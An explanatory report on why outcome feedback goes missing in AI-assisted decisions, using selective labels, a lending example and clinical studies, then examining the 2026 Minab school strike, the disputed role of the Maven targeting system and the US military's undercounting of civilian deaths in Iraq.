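# Outcome feedback in AI-assisted decisions: why it is often missing and what that costs

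## What outcome feedback is and how it goes missing

Outcome feedback is information about what happened after a decision, returned to the people who make such decisions or maintain the model behind them. For example, a bank learns that a borrower repaid, or a doctor learns that a patient she sent home came back three days later with pneumonia. In many such decisions, an AI model now takes in data and produces a score or recommendation, a person usually weighs it, and somebody acts. This sequence from data to action is the decision pipeline. People can't really settle whether it produced a good decision without knowing what happened afterward.

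Organisations also collect process feedback, meaning reactions to a recommendation, such as approvals, overrides and appeal rulings. It takes little time or money to collect and is easy to mistake for outcome feedback. But a nurse who overrides a sepsis alert shows only that she disagreed with it. An appeal panel that restores a deleted post has given a second opinion on the post but has not established whether it hurt anyone. *Feedback for Emergency Ambulance Staff*, a 2023 review, separates patient outcome feedback, which tells a crew what happened to its patients, from audits of clinical performance. A crew could follow every protocol, score well in the audit and never hear that the patient died. A model tuned on process feedback gets better at predicting what its users will accept, including where they are wrong.

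### From a result to a correction

Before a result can improve anything it has to get through five steps.

1. The result occurs. A loan that nobody makes produces no repayment and no default.
2. Someone observes it and writes it down.
3. Someone joins it to the particular decision and model output that preceded it. This is linkage.
4. Someone analyses enough linked results to tell a pattern from bad luck.
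5. Someone with the authority to do so changes the model, the data or the working practice.

A failure at any step is enough to lose the result. Linking an outcome to the earlier decision is mostly clerical work, but it is possible only if the pipeline saved the model version, the model's output and what the person did next under an identifier that the outcome record shares. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists both fragmented logs and a shortage of reliable correct answers among the barriers that practitioners described.

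Some feedback loops are nearly complete. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes Assess-AI, a registry for AI tools that read medical images. A language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, software compares them with the imaging tool's output, and clinical administrators inspect the disagreements and send what they confirm back to the monitoring system. This process checks the tool against a radiologist's reading, not against the patient's outcome. It still goes further than most systems, since Nirujan and colleagues found that existing mechanisms rarely connect monitoring signals, model histories and human accountability into closed loops.

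Figures on how often outcome feedback arrives are scarce and indirect. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. This number is only a hint, because a plan doesn't guarantee feedback and a hospital may monitor a tool whose maker has no plan.

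Outcome feedback is often missing even in laboratory studies, where the experimenter usually knows the right answer and could give it to participants. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI advice and found that 10 gave participants outcome feedback. An earlier survey they cite found 6 in 124. They also compared each human–AI team with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. Teams without feedback scored 0.17 standardised units lower and teams with it scored 0.12 higher, though neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. The gap was wider where the AI also explained its advice, with teams scoring 0.31 lower without feedback and 0.30 higher with it. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about the ten that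 gave it may explain the difference.

### Where the chain breaks

A label is the recorded answer that a developer checks a prediction against, such as "repaid" or "had sepsis". Labels are selective when outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) and illustrated it with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will miss the hearing only if the judge releases them.

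*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for two kinds of missing outcome. The outcome may exist but stay hidden, like disease in a patient nobody tests, or it may never occur, like repayment of a refused loan. A hospital can sometimes test the patient later, but a lender cannot find out whether a refused loan would have been repaid. Similarly, when doctors end life support for a comatose patient because they expect no recovery, nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses expert guesses about recovery in such cases.

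An altered outcome is observed, but the action that the prediction prompted has changed it, so it no longer shows whether the prediction was right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors give fluids and a steroid, the pressure holds, and the useful warning is counted as a false alarm. The distortion can also make the model look better than it is. If doctors withhold treatment from patients the model predicts will die, more of them die and the model looks right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) sets out when a model can keep its measured accuracy after deployment and still do harm.

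Outcome feedback most often goes missing because it is delayed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) uses records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. The outcome was whether a child was placed outside the home within 730 days of the call. A team that used a model to help screen calls today would have to wait two years to check its predictions. By then, drift may have made the model less accurate. Drift is a change in the data or in how the data relate to outcomes. A team can spot a change in the incoming data, such as older patients or a new hospital scanner, straight away and without outcomes, but it needs the delayed outcomes to spot a change in how the data relate to them.

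Often the result is available, on time and unaltered, but nobody opens the file that contains it. Emergency clinicians interviewed for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* (2024) had difficulty tracking their patients. Some looked up charts out of curiosity. Otherwise, one said, they often heard nothing unless the patient came back as a "bounce back". This feedback is skewed because it leaves out patients who go to a different hospital or die at home.

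An institution may also hold the result and not pass it on. For example, an ambulance crew may never learn the hospital's final diagnosis of a patient they handed over. In *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback* (2025), a survey of German ambulance staff, 95.4% of respondents said they would use an official way to find out. The obstacle in this case may be largely practical, but elsewhere it is self-interest. A participant in the NIST workshops spoke of "incentives to shield from disclosure" information that is useful to society and awkward for whoever holds it.

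Labels can also be poor proxies for what matters. This problem is harder to notice because every step of the chain can appear to work. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) use the term "target variable bias" for the gap between the outcome that decision makers care about and the one in the database. A model may predict the cost of care instead of medical need, re-arrest instead of reoffending, or a supervisor's review instead of job performance. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier research in which a poor choice of label produced racial disparities in access to health resources.

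Their framework has five sources of this bias, and only one is bad measurement in the everyday sense. The others are:

- effects of the intervention itself, which produce altered outcomes;
- selective labels;
- selection bias, where past decision makers accepted some groups more readily than others and so left a lopsided record;
- confounding, where something absent from the data, such as what a caller said on the telephone, influenced both the decision and the outcome.

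These four arise only where the decision can affect the outcome or whether anyone observes it. Many laboratory experiments use tasks where it cannot, such as judging the nutrients in a meal, so they provide little evidence about most of the problem.

The usual test, on data held out from training, cannot show how well a label matches the thing it stands for, because no dataset contains that thing. One partial check is to train a model on one label and see whether it also predicts several other labels for the same thing. Another is the "oracle test", a thought experiment in which the developer supposes that a model predicts the label perfectly and asks what would still be worrying. If the label is medical bills, one worry would be sick people who have no bills because they cannot get to a doctor.

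### A worked example

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and accepts 600. Of those borrowers, 30 default. Of the 400 people it refuses, 240 would have repaid, though in real life nobody would know this number.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Refused | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

The lender sees 30 mistakes in 600 decisions, an error rate of 5%. The true count is 30 bad loans plus 240 wrongful refusals, or 270 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, which is 27%.

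Without the outcomes of refused applicants, the lender cannot calculate two standard accuracy measures, sensitivity and positive predictive value. If the lender's model is treated as a detector of likely defaulters, a refusal is a flag. A false positive is a case wrongly flagged (the 240 refused applicants who would have repaid), and a false negative is a case wrongly left unflagged (the 30 approved applicants who defaulted). Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 160 of the 190 defaulters, or 84%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 160 of the 400 refused applicants, or 40%. Both calculations need the 160, and the lender cannot see how the "Refused" row splits into 240 and 160.

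In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering missing outcome feedback as a graduate student advising a microlending company. When human loan officers had made a loan that the AI would have refused, repayment records showed which of them was right. But there were no repayment records for applicants the officers had refused and the AI would have accepted. D'Amour adds that defaults, which are visible in the records, mostly hurt the lender, while mistaken refusals, which are not, mostly hurt the applicant.

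Regular retraining can't expose the problem if the lender retrains only on the 600 accepted loans. Imagine a second lender with the same 600 borrowers, whose 400 refused applicants would all have defaulted. Its true error rate is 3%. The two lenders' training files are identical, so any learning procedure will produce the same model for both, with the same measured error rate of 5%. The file would also be the same if all 400 would have repaid, although the true error rate would then be 43%. Testing on loans set aside from the 600 doesn't help, and neither would having six million accepted loans. To narrow the range of possible error rates, the lender needs information from outside the file, such as the results of accepting some applicants at random or the record of more lenient loan officers. Otherwise it has to assume that refused applicants behave like accepted ones with similar data, which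 is itself in doubt.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the lender wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of outcome Y for an applicant with characteristics X, but training on accepted cases gives P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the same chance among applicants whom a human accepted (D = 1). Statisticians often correct lopsided samples by giving extra weight to under-represented cases, but that requires every kind of case to have some chance of appearing. If the lender always refuses a certain kind of applicant, the sample contains no such applicants to weight. Retraining can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which a model retrained only on accepted cases reaches the limit of its permitted range, and proves that such models can end up arbitrarily far from the right one.

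Heart medicine offers a real example of something similar. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. The models predicted which patients would then need a stent or bypass. Their performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the predicted outcome above a random patient without it. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the model tends to rank patients in the wrong order. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients, but only 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients.

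Untested people have no catheter result, so Schubert and colleagues used serious cardiac events within 30 days instead, and the two ranges are not strictly comparable. But models trained on kinds of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG did much better, at 0.680 to 0.709, so the change of outcome probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Schubert and colleagues propose that the problem comes from how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking ECG gets a catheter only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, then, a normal-looking ECG can go with disease, and a model given only the ECG learns that pattern and applies it to everyone. In their simulations, the failure appeared even when the model estimated risk among tested patients perfectly.

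### What missing feedback costs

People find errors late or never. Dolin and colleagues write that people usually check a clinical model by occasionally reviewing its average performance by hand, and warn that significant harm may already have occurred by the time clinicians notice a decline. The lender never learns that 240 of its refusals were wrong.

Models also get worse through maintenance meant to improve them. A team that sees fewer blood pressure crises than its model predicted may lower the model's risk estimates, when in fact the warnings prevented the other crises. A careful team can make this mistake if it updates the model using only the outcomes it observed.

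A third problem is that missing outcome feedback makes it hard to assign responsibility. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers judge most automated decision systems on predictive accuracy, with no mechanism to hold anyone accountable for results in use. Blame for a failure could fall on the model's developer, the people who prepared the data, the outside supplier, the team that deployed the model or the person who acted on its output, and Nirujan and colleagues argue that determining who is responsible requires records that connect all of them. A refused loan applicant who would have repaid cannot prove it, so no complaint gets started. If the records are not linked, an investigator who knows that a patient died still cannot tell whether the alert failed to fire, fired and went unread, or ran on the wrong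 data.

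## The 2026 Minab school strike and the damage review that was not ordered

Unlike most lenders, the US military has a standing procedure for finding out what its decisions did. In a battle damage assessment, analysts estimate in stages what a strike hit and what effect it had. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages, which indicated that the US was responsible. But nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, according to three anonymous sources in Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

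### The three phases of battle damage assessment

US joint doctrine, the common guidance for all the armed services, divides the assessment into three phases:

1. physical damage, or what the weapon hit and broke;
2. functional damage, or whether the target can still do its job;
3. the effect on the wider target system that the target belonged to.

Suppose a missile hits a radar station. In phase one, analysts study images of the strike and estimate how much of the building was destroyed. In phase two, they ask whether the radar still works, since the equipment can survive even if the roof is destroyed. In phase three, they ask how much the strike weakened the enemy's air defences as a whole. If three other radars cover the same sky, destroying one may have achieved little.

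The third phase also draws on far more evidence. Cohen says the first two cover basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target. In phase three, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence to determine what happened and how it affected the broader mission.

All of these questions presuppose that the target was a radar station. If it was really a clinic that somebody had entered in the database as a radar station, an analyst can correctly answer in phase one that the missile hit the intended building and in phase two that nothing in the building works any more, and the strike is recorded as a success.

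| What the target really was | Missile lands where aimed | Missile lands elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| What the database described | Recorded as a success | Recorded as a miss |
| Something else | Recorded as a success | Recorded as a miss |

The two rows are identical, so nobody can work out how many targets were wrongly chosen from a tally of hits and misses. The label records whether the intended target was destroyed, but what matters is whether the strike destroyed a military objective without wrongly killing anyone. Guerdan and colleagues call this kind of mismatch target variable bias.

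The number of strikes makes this more serious. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. If the database had misdescribed a hypothetical 1% of those 13,000 targets, and every missile had landed where its crew aimed it, the records would list 130 mistaken strikes as successes.

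Analysts can look beyond the official question. At Minab they recognised the school quickly, but by then there were photographs of the ruins and graves, and journalists worldwide were asking about them. A mistaken strike on an isolated building that nobody photographed would be much easier to miss. The formal purpose of phase three is to measure military effect, but it probably offers the best chance of catching such a mistake internally, because analysts examine all the available information about the site.

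In phase three of the procedure, analysts are supposed to ask whether the strikes are working. A count of targets struck measures activity. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. In July the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers.

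### The strike and its first explanations

Within four days, outsiders had worked out roughly what happened. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026), published on 4 March, used commercial satellite images from Planet. The images suggested that the school had been hit in a precision airstrike on a neighbouring Iranian military complex, possibly because of outdated targeting information. The strike also damaged a clinic in the complex.

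On 5 March, Reuters reported that an initial military investigation had found that US forces were likely responsible for the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Six days later, The Washington Post (2026) cited people who attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. A UN fact-finding mission later concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

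Counts of the dead differ. The UN mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, so 168 appears both as a count of children and as a minimum for all deaths. Totals in news reports range from 156, including 120 children, in O'Connor's article to 175 in Defense One (2026).

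The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he did not know who was to blame, then promised to accept the Pentagon's findings. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

### How the school stayed on the target list

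The American target database had been wrong about the school for years. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images from 2013 in which the school and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps shared one compound. In images from 2016, a fence separates the two and the school has its own entrance, but the database still listed the school as a Guard Corps facility in 2026.

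At least one analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The analyst used a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the observation never reached the commanders who later chose targets. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

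The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB. The Pentagon already knew about these problems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, drew attention to long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some of the military's target data was 10 or 20 years old.

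Old pictures alone may not explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the fence was built. If both dates are right, the fence was already visible in the pictures, and the reviewers either missed it or trusted the description that came with them. A reviewer who has read "Guard Corps facility" has little reason to think the walls and buildings in the picture belong to a school.

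Planners also had a general warning. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. They said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The alerts may have covered so much of the list that heeding them all would have meant postponing the attack or dropping many targets. That would help explain the decision, but it would also mean that commanders knew they were relying on much unchecked information.

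There were other chances to catch the error. In the last day or two before a strike, human reviewers normally look over the targets again, and if something seems odd they can ask for a detailed computer vision comparison of new and old satellite images. Military experts interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said it was unclear whether anyone had asked for one. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but the newspaper could not establish whether Central Command had used it. Civilian-harm specialists, whose team had lost staff to cuts, did not assess the site.

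### Why phase three did not begin

Officials "knew within days" after the school was hit how the mistake had happened, one source told CNN, because the information was so obviously old. It is therefore unclear how much a third phase would have added.

A phase three review probably wouldn't have changed the basic explanation for the strike, but it could have shown whether the stale entry for one building in Minab was an isolated mistake or a warning about thousands of other strikes. Cohen writes that the military would likely have benefited from a fuller analysis because of the broader gaps in the targeting database. Analysts already working with the imagery and intelligence would have been well placed to look for similar entries, although the standard definition of phase three doesn't require them to.

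Instead, the Pentagon launched a formal investigation in March. The Public's Radio reported that it would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. Pentagon officials said they had assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, whom they did not name. According to members of Congress, the general submitted an initial report in April, and Central Command has held it since.

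The interviews had the most obvious practical use, because people who had worked on the strike could explain which warnings they saw, what they assumed and how much time they had. But Cohen's sources said that Central Command "locked down" what the investigators learned and let only a handful of officers see it, while other commanders were still launching strikes against Iran. In terms of the five steps from a result to a correction, people had observed the outcome, linked it to a decision and begun to analyse it, but then kept the analysis from many of those making the same kind of decision.

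A US official defended the arrangement to Cohen, saying that the independent investigation was meant to supersede phase three and that the two could not happen at the same time. According to the official, the first review showed that the case needed a thorough inquiry by a body outside Central Command, with no ties to any agency involved in the strike. The official said the delay after April came from a need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

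Cohen's sources disagreed. One said that both "could have happened at the same time if they chose to". This source said that the DIA's review would not have determined fault, but that investigators could have used it as evidence. The sources also said that omitting a full intelligence review after such a noteworthy strike was unprecedented.

The official's concern about independence is reasonable, because the DIA oversees the database that contained the wrong entry and would have been examining a failure partly of its own making. But this is a reason to keep the agency from assigning blame, which the sources say phase three would not have involved. The DIA had also taken part in the earlier, more superficial review. The claim that the two inquiries could not run at the same time is harder to assess, because the official gave no practical obstacle, such as a shortage of analysts or a risk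 of contaminating testimony. Studying satellite images does not obviously interfere with interviewing officers.

An investigator trying to establish fault has good reasons to work slowly and restrict access to testimony. But a commander choosing tomorrow's targets needs to know today that the entries may be wrong, even if it takes another year to decide who should have fixed them. By replacing phase three with the investigation, the Pentagon made commanders depend on the slower process for that warning.

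### The 2025 assessment of Iran's nuclear sites

Another explanation for the missing review, according to Cohen's sources, is that senior leaders did not want to see its results. One source said the Pentagon "was in damage control" and that leaders there and at Central Command wanted to avoid a repeat of what had happened a year earlier.

In June 2025 the US bombed nuclear facilities in Iran, and Trump announced that they had been "obliterated". The DIA then assessed, based on a phase three analysis, that the strikes had not obliterated Iran's capabilities. CNN reported the assessment's conclusions. The White House and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were furious, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

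According to a source of Cohen's, Central Command had not expressly asked for the 2025 review. The DIA assumed that it should do the in-depth analysis, as it traditionally did. In 2026 nobody asked for a review either, and after four months the agency had not started one. Its director had been dismissed after unwelcome findings, which would have given the agency an obvious reason to wait for an order.

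This evidence about incentives falls well short of proof. Kruse was dismissed after the assessment, but Cohen's article does not establish that he was dismissed because of it. The people describing the leaders' motives are anonymous and may have grievances. The official explanation, that an independent investigation replaced phase three, could also be true for some of those involved, even if others were glad to avoid the DIA's conclusions.

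Still, the incentive would exist whatever the leaders' motives were, and whether or not the 2025 assessment was accurate, because analysts respond to what they think will happen to them. If officers see that a finding of failure, unlike a finding of success, may end a career, fewer will volunteer to look for failure. Just Security, a legal and policy forum, examined how the military investigates such cases and found that formal and informal signals from commanders can significantly shape the scope and outcome of an investigation. Outcome feedback then becomes selective, with results missing because they are bad, and no statistical correction can repair that.

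Secrecy adds to the problem. Cohen's sources said the Pentagon and Central Command restricted basic planning details that the services had normally shared, using classification powers usually reserved for highly sensitive information. A separate US official attributed this reluctance to share to White House pressure to prove that the war had gone well.

### The dispute over Maven

The Maven Smart System is software from Palantir that brings together satellite images, radar and other intelligence so that staff can select targets and plan strikes. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. It also takes in material from large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which scans and summarises documents. How much any of this contributed to the Minab strike is disputed.

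In March, Albergotti reported for Semafor that humans were to blame. Former officials and others interviewed for the article said the Guard Corps complex would have been a "deliberate target", meaning one selected in advance. They said it had probably been added to a list that the US has built up over decades and that military lawyers review, whereas AI mostly helped the military identify unknown or moving targets. They also thought AI was unlikely to make this error, since an internet search would have turned up the school. Officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) also thought that new technology was an unlikely cause and that a common kind of human error was more likely.

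Bloomberg later published a different account, citing people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, military records still labelled the school as a Guard Corps facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. The summary also says that some people at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on lists of proposed targets now took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier conflicts.

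The two accounts are compatible in many respects. Both start from a database entry that people had failed to correct, and in both, people approved the strike. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call, and none of these accounts contradicts that.

The disagreement is about what happened in between. If Albergotti's sources are right, the school was on an old list and planners would have struck it with or without Maven. If Bloomberg's are right, Maven may have helped move a doubtful entry from a long list of possible targets to a short list for the first day, and made it look as though someone had checked it. The argument that AI would have spotted the school also depends on what data the AI had. A system with access to public listings and recent images could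 have found the school, but one that relies on the target database will repeat its mistakes, and may rank a mistaken entry highly if the entry describes something important.

Officials' descriptions leave Maven's role unclear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that the system, with Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets. These statements may all be true if suggesting a target is different from selecting one, but the difference matters less when a reviewer has only minutes to reject a suggestion.

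Investigators could answer much of this from Maven's records. They would want to know whether Maven recommended the school or only displayed it, where it ranked the school, whether the reviewer saw a warning about the age of the intelligence, and how long the reviewer spent on the entry. They would also want to know what happened to similar entries that nobody put through Maven. Without such records, nobody can tell which part of the decision pipeline to repair, which is the linkage problem again.

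The remedy depends on whether the database was the only fault. If it was, the Pentagon should focus on updating entries and connecting its intelligence tools. If reviewers also trusted Maven too much, better data would fix this error but leave them just as likely to approve the next one. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error. For Lewis, the biggest risk lies less in whether a human or a machine decides than in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". A military that does not assess the effects of operations involving AI cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

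### Changes at Central Command

Some of the lessons reached the people who run the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made to Maven by September. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command added more publicly available information to its targeting process and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

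These are sensible responses to what went wrong. They also bear on the dispute over Maven, because the new functions are close to the checks that Albergotti's sources thought AI could have performed. This suggests that the version in use in February did not perform those checks, or performed them less well.

But Maven still cannot correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases. If it flags an anomaly, people must investigate it and then change the entry. The analyst's observation in 2019 did not lead to such a change. More flags will help only if the people receiving them have the time and authority to act, and commanders had reportedly bypassed the warnings they already had. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence could lead to another deadly mistake.

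All of the reported changes also apply before a strike. They should make mistakes less common, but they would not show how many Central Command is still making. Someone would have to review a sample of struck targets, including those recorded as successes, and establish what each building had really been. Without that check, a drop in reported errors after the overhaul could mean either that targeting had improved or that fewer errors had come to light.

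### The unpublished inquiry

The changes to Maven suggest that the military may have learned from its inquiry without publishing it. But without the findings, Congress and independent experts cannot check whether the changes address the causes, or whether the investigators examined Maven's role at all.

Pressure to publish the findings has grown since the summer. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted that there was still no final accounting after more than 120 days, although the military had evidence almost immediately. On 13 July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week. When Fox News asked Trump whether he would release them, he said he would have to speak to the generals and added, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

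In October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a public release date by the 26th. On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) also covered the plan. On 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had yet to release its findings.

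## How often militaries learn whom their strikes killed

Minab was a single, unusually visible strike. To find out how often a military learns that it has killed civilians, someone has to start from a list of strikes, visit each site and ask who died there. Journalists did this in northern Iraq after Iraqi forces, backed by a US-led coalition's aircraft, drove out Islamic State (ISIS).

The strikes, which took place between 2014 and early 2018, show how well the US military checked its results. People do that checking with video, logs and reports from the ground, whatever software helped to choose the target. Most of the strikes predate today's AI targeting tools, so they can't show how accurate those tools are.

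### A survey of 103 strike sites

For *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) surveyed three areas that ISIS had held: the centre of the small town of Shura, the centre of the larger town of Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood in eastern Mosul. They visited the sites of all 103 airstrikes in those areas during ISIS rule, including strikes that nobody had reported as harming anyone.

They interviewed witnesses, compared satellite images from before and after, and searched the debris for bomb fragments and for weapons or other signs of fighters. They also mapped the houses where ISIS members had lived and checked each allegation with local administrators, security forces or health officials.

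The Iraqi air force had bombed the same towns, so the reporters also needed to know who had carried out each strike. Analysts at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar compared the 103 locations with the coalition's strike log. They classed a site as probably hit by the coalition only if the log listed a strike within 50 metres. The reporters also tried a limit of 600 metres, because they had found errors in the log.

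| Distance to a logged coalition strike | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 metres | 30 | 6 | at least 21 |
| Up to 600 metres | 65 | 15 | at least 54 |

With either limit, at least one strike in five had killed a civilian. The coalition's data showed 89 such strikes out of more than 14,000 in Iraq, or one in 157, so the rate on the ground was 31 times as high. At the official rate, a group of 30 strikes would most likely include none that killed a civilian, but this group included six.

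The figure of 31 is rough. It compares strikes in three built-up places with strikes across the whole country, some of which presumably hit open ground where few civilians lived. But the survey also left out western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths of the war, and all strikes after December 2016, when more commanders gained the power to call them in. The national rate could therefore have been lower or higher than one in five. Even so, the official rate is very unlikely to be right. In about one square mile of central Qaiyara, 13 of 40 airstrikes killed a total of 43 civilians. The coalition had acknowledged one civilian death in or near the town, and the Iraqi air force had acknowledged none.

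Coalition officials usually blamed civilian deaths on fighters who hid among the population, but in the survey this seemed to explain only about a third of the deadly strikes. In about half of them, Khan and Gopal could find no ISIS target nearby, and many of these strikes appeared to be based on poor or outdated intelligence. Three weeks after they published, the coalition had still not responded publicly, according to Airwars (2017), a London group that monitors civilian deaths from airstrikes.

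### The Pentagon's own assessments

When someone reports that a strike may have killed civilians, the US military writes a credibility assessment, a short review of whether the strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians. The coalition had produced at least 2,866 of these assessments on Iraq and Syria, and Khan (2021), writing in The New York Times, obtained 1,311 of them through information requests and lawsuits. In 216 of the 1,311, the military had judged the report of civilian harm credible.

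Investigators had visited the site of the strike in one of the 1,311 cases. They had interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for US Central Command, replied that investigators might be unable to reach a site or talk to people in hostile territory. This is a fair explanation for a strike on a city that ISIS still held, but a weaker one for the months and years afterwards, when reporters visited about 60 sites from credible cases and three dozen others. The coalition could have sent people to a sample of sites once the fighting had moved on, but it did not routinely do so.

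The military's death tolls were much more accurate when outsiders had investigated at the site. About 37% of the credible cases began with a ground investigation by journalists or a nongovernmental organisation, and in those the military's toll roughly matched the outside one. In the other credible cases that Khan's team checked, the true toll was nearly double what the military had acknowledged.

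US forces have also gathered such information themselves. Several commanders in Afghanistan ordered an investigation of every possible civilian casualty, and the results helped the military identify changes to its guidance and tactics. Those commanders had troops on the ground, whereas the campaign against ISIS relied mainly on aircraft and local partners, so it had far fewer of its own people who could see who had died.

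### What video from above misses

The military relied mostly on video of the strike and its aftermath instead of visiting the site. Video shows people in the open or in vehicles fairly well, but not a family under a collapsed roof or someone standing under a shop awning. Strikes on buildings also tend to kill more people, so video is least reliable for the strikes that tend to be deadliest. Military sources helped identify 168 of 191 credible incidents in the war against ISIS, yet outside reports accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017.

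Recordings were often too short as well. In January 2017 a strike in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul killed 16 civilians. The 82 seconds of footage taken afterwards showed no dead or injured civilians, and the military rejected the report of deaths. It acknowledged them in September 2020, after years of questions from the newspaper. Rescuers often waited before approaching a bombed building because they feared a second strike, so footage that ended after a minute or two would not show them carrying out the bodies.

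Sometimes there was no video to review because equipment had failed or the unit had not kept the recording. One analyst who captured strike imagery told Khan that superior officers would have the cameras "look somewhere else" when they knew they had hit a bad target. This is one anonymous person's account, but it describes a deliberate choice rather than a technical limit, such as a camera's inability to see through a roof.

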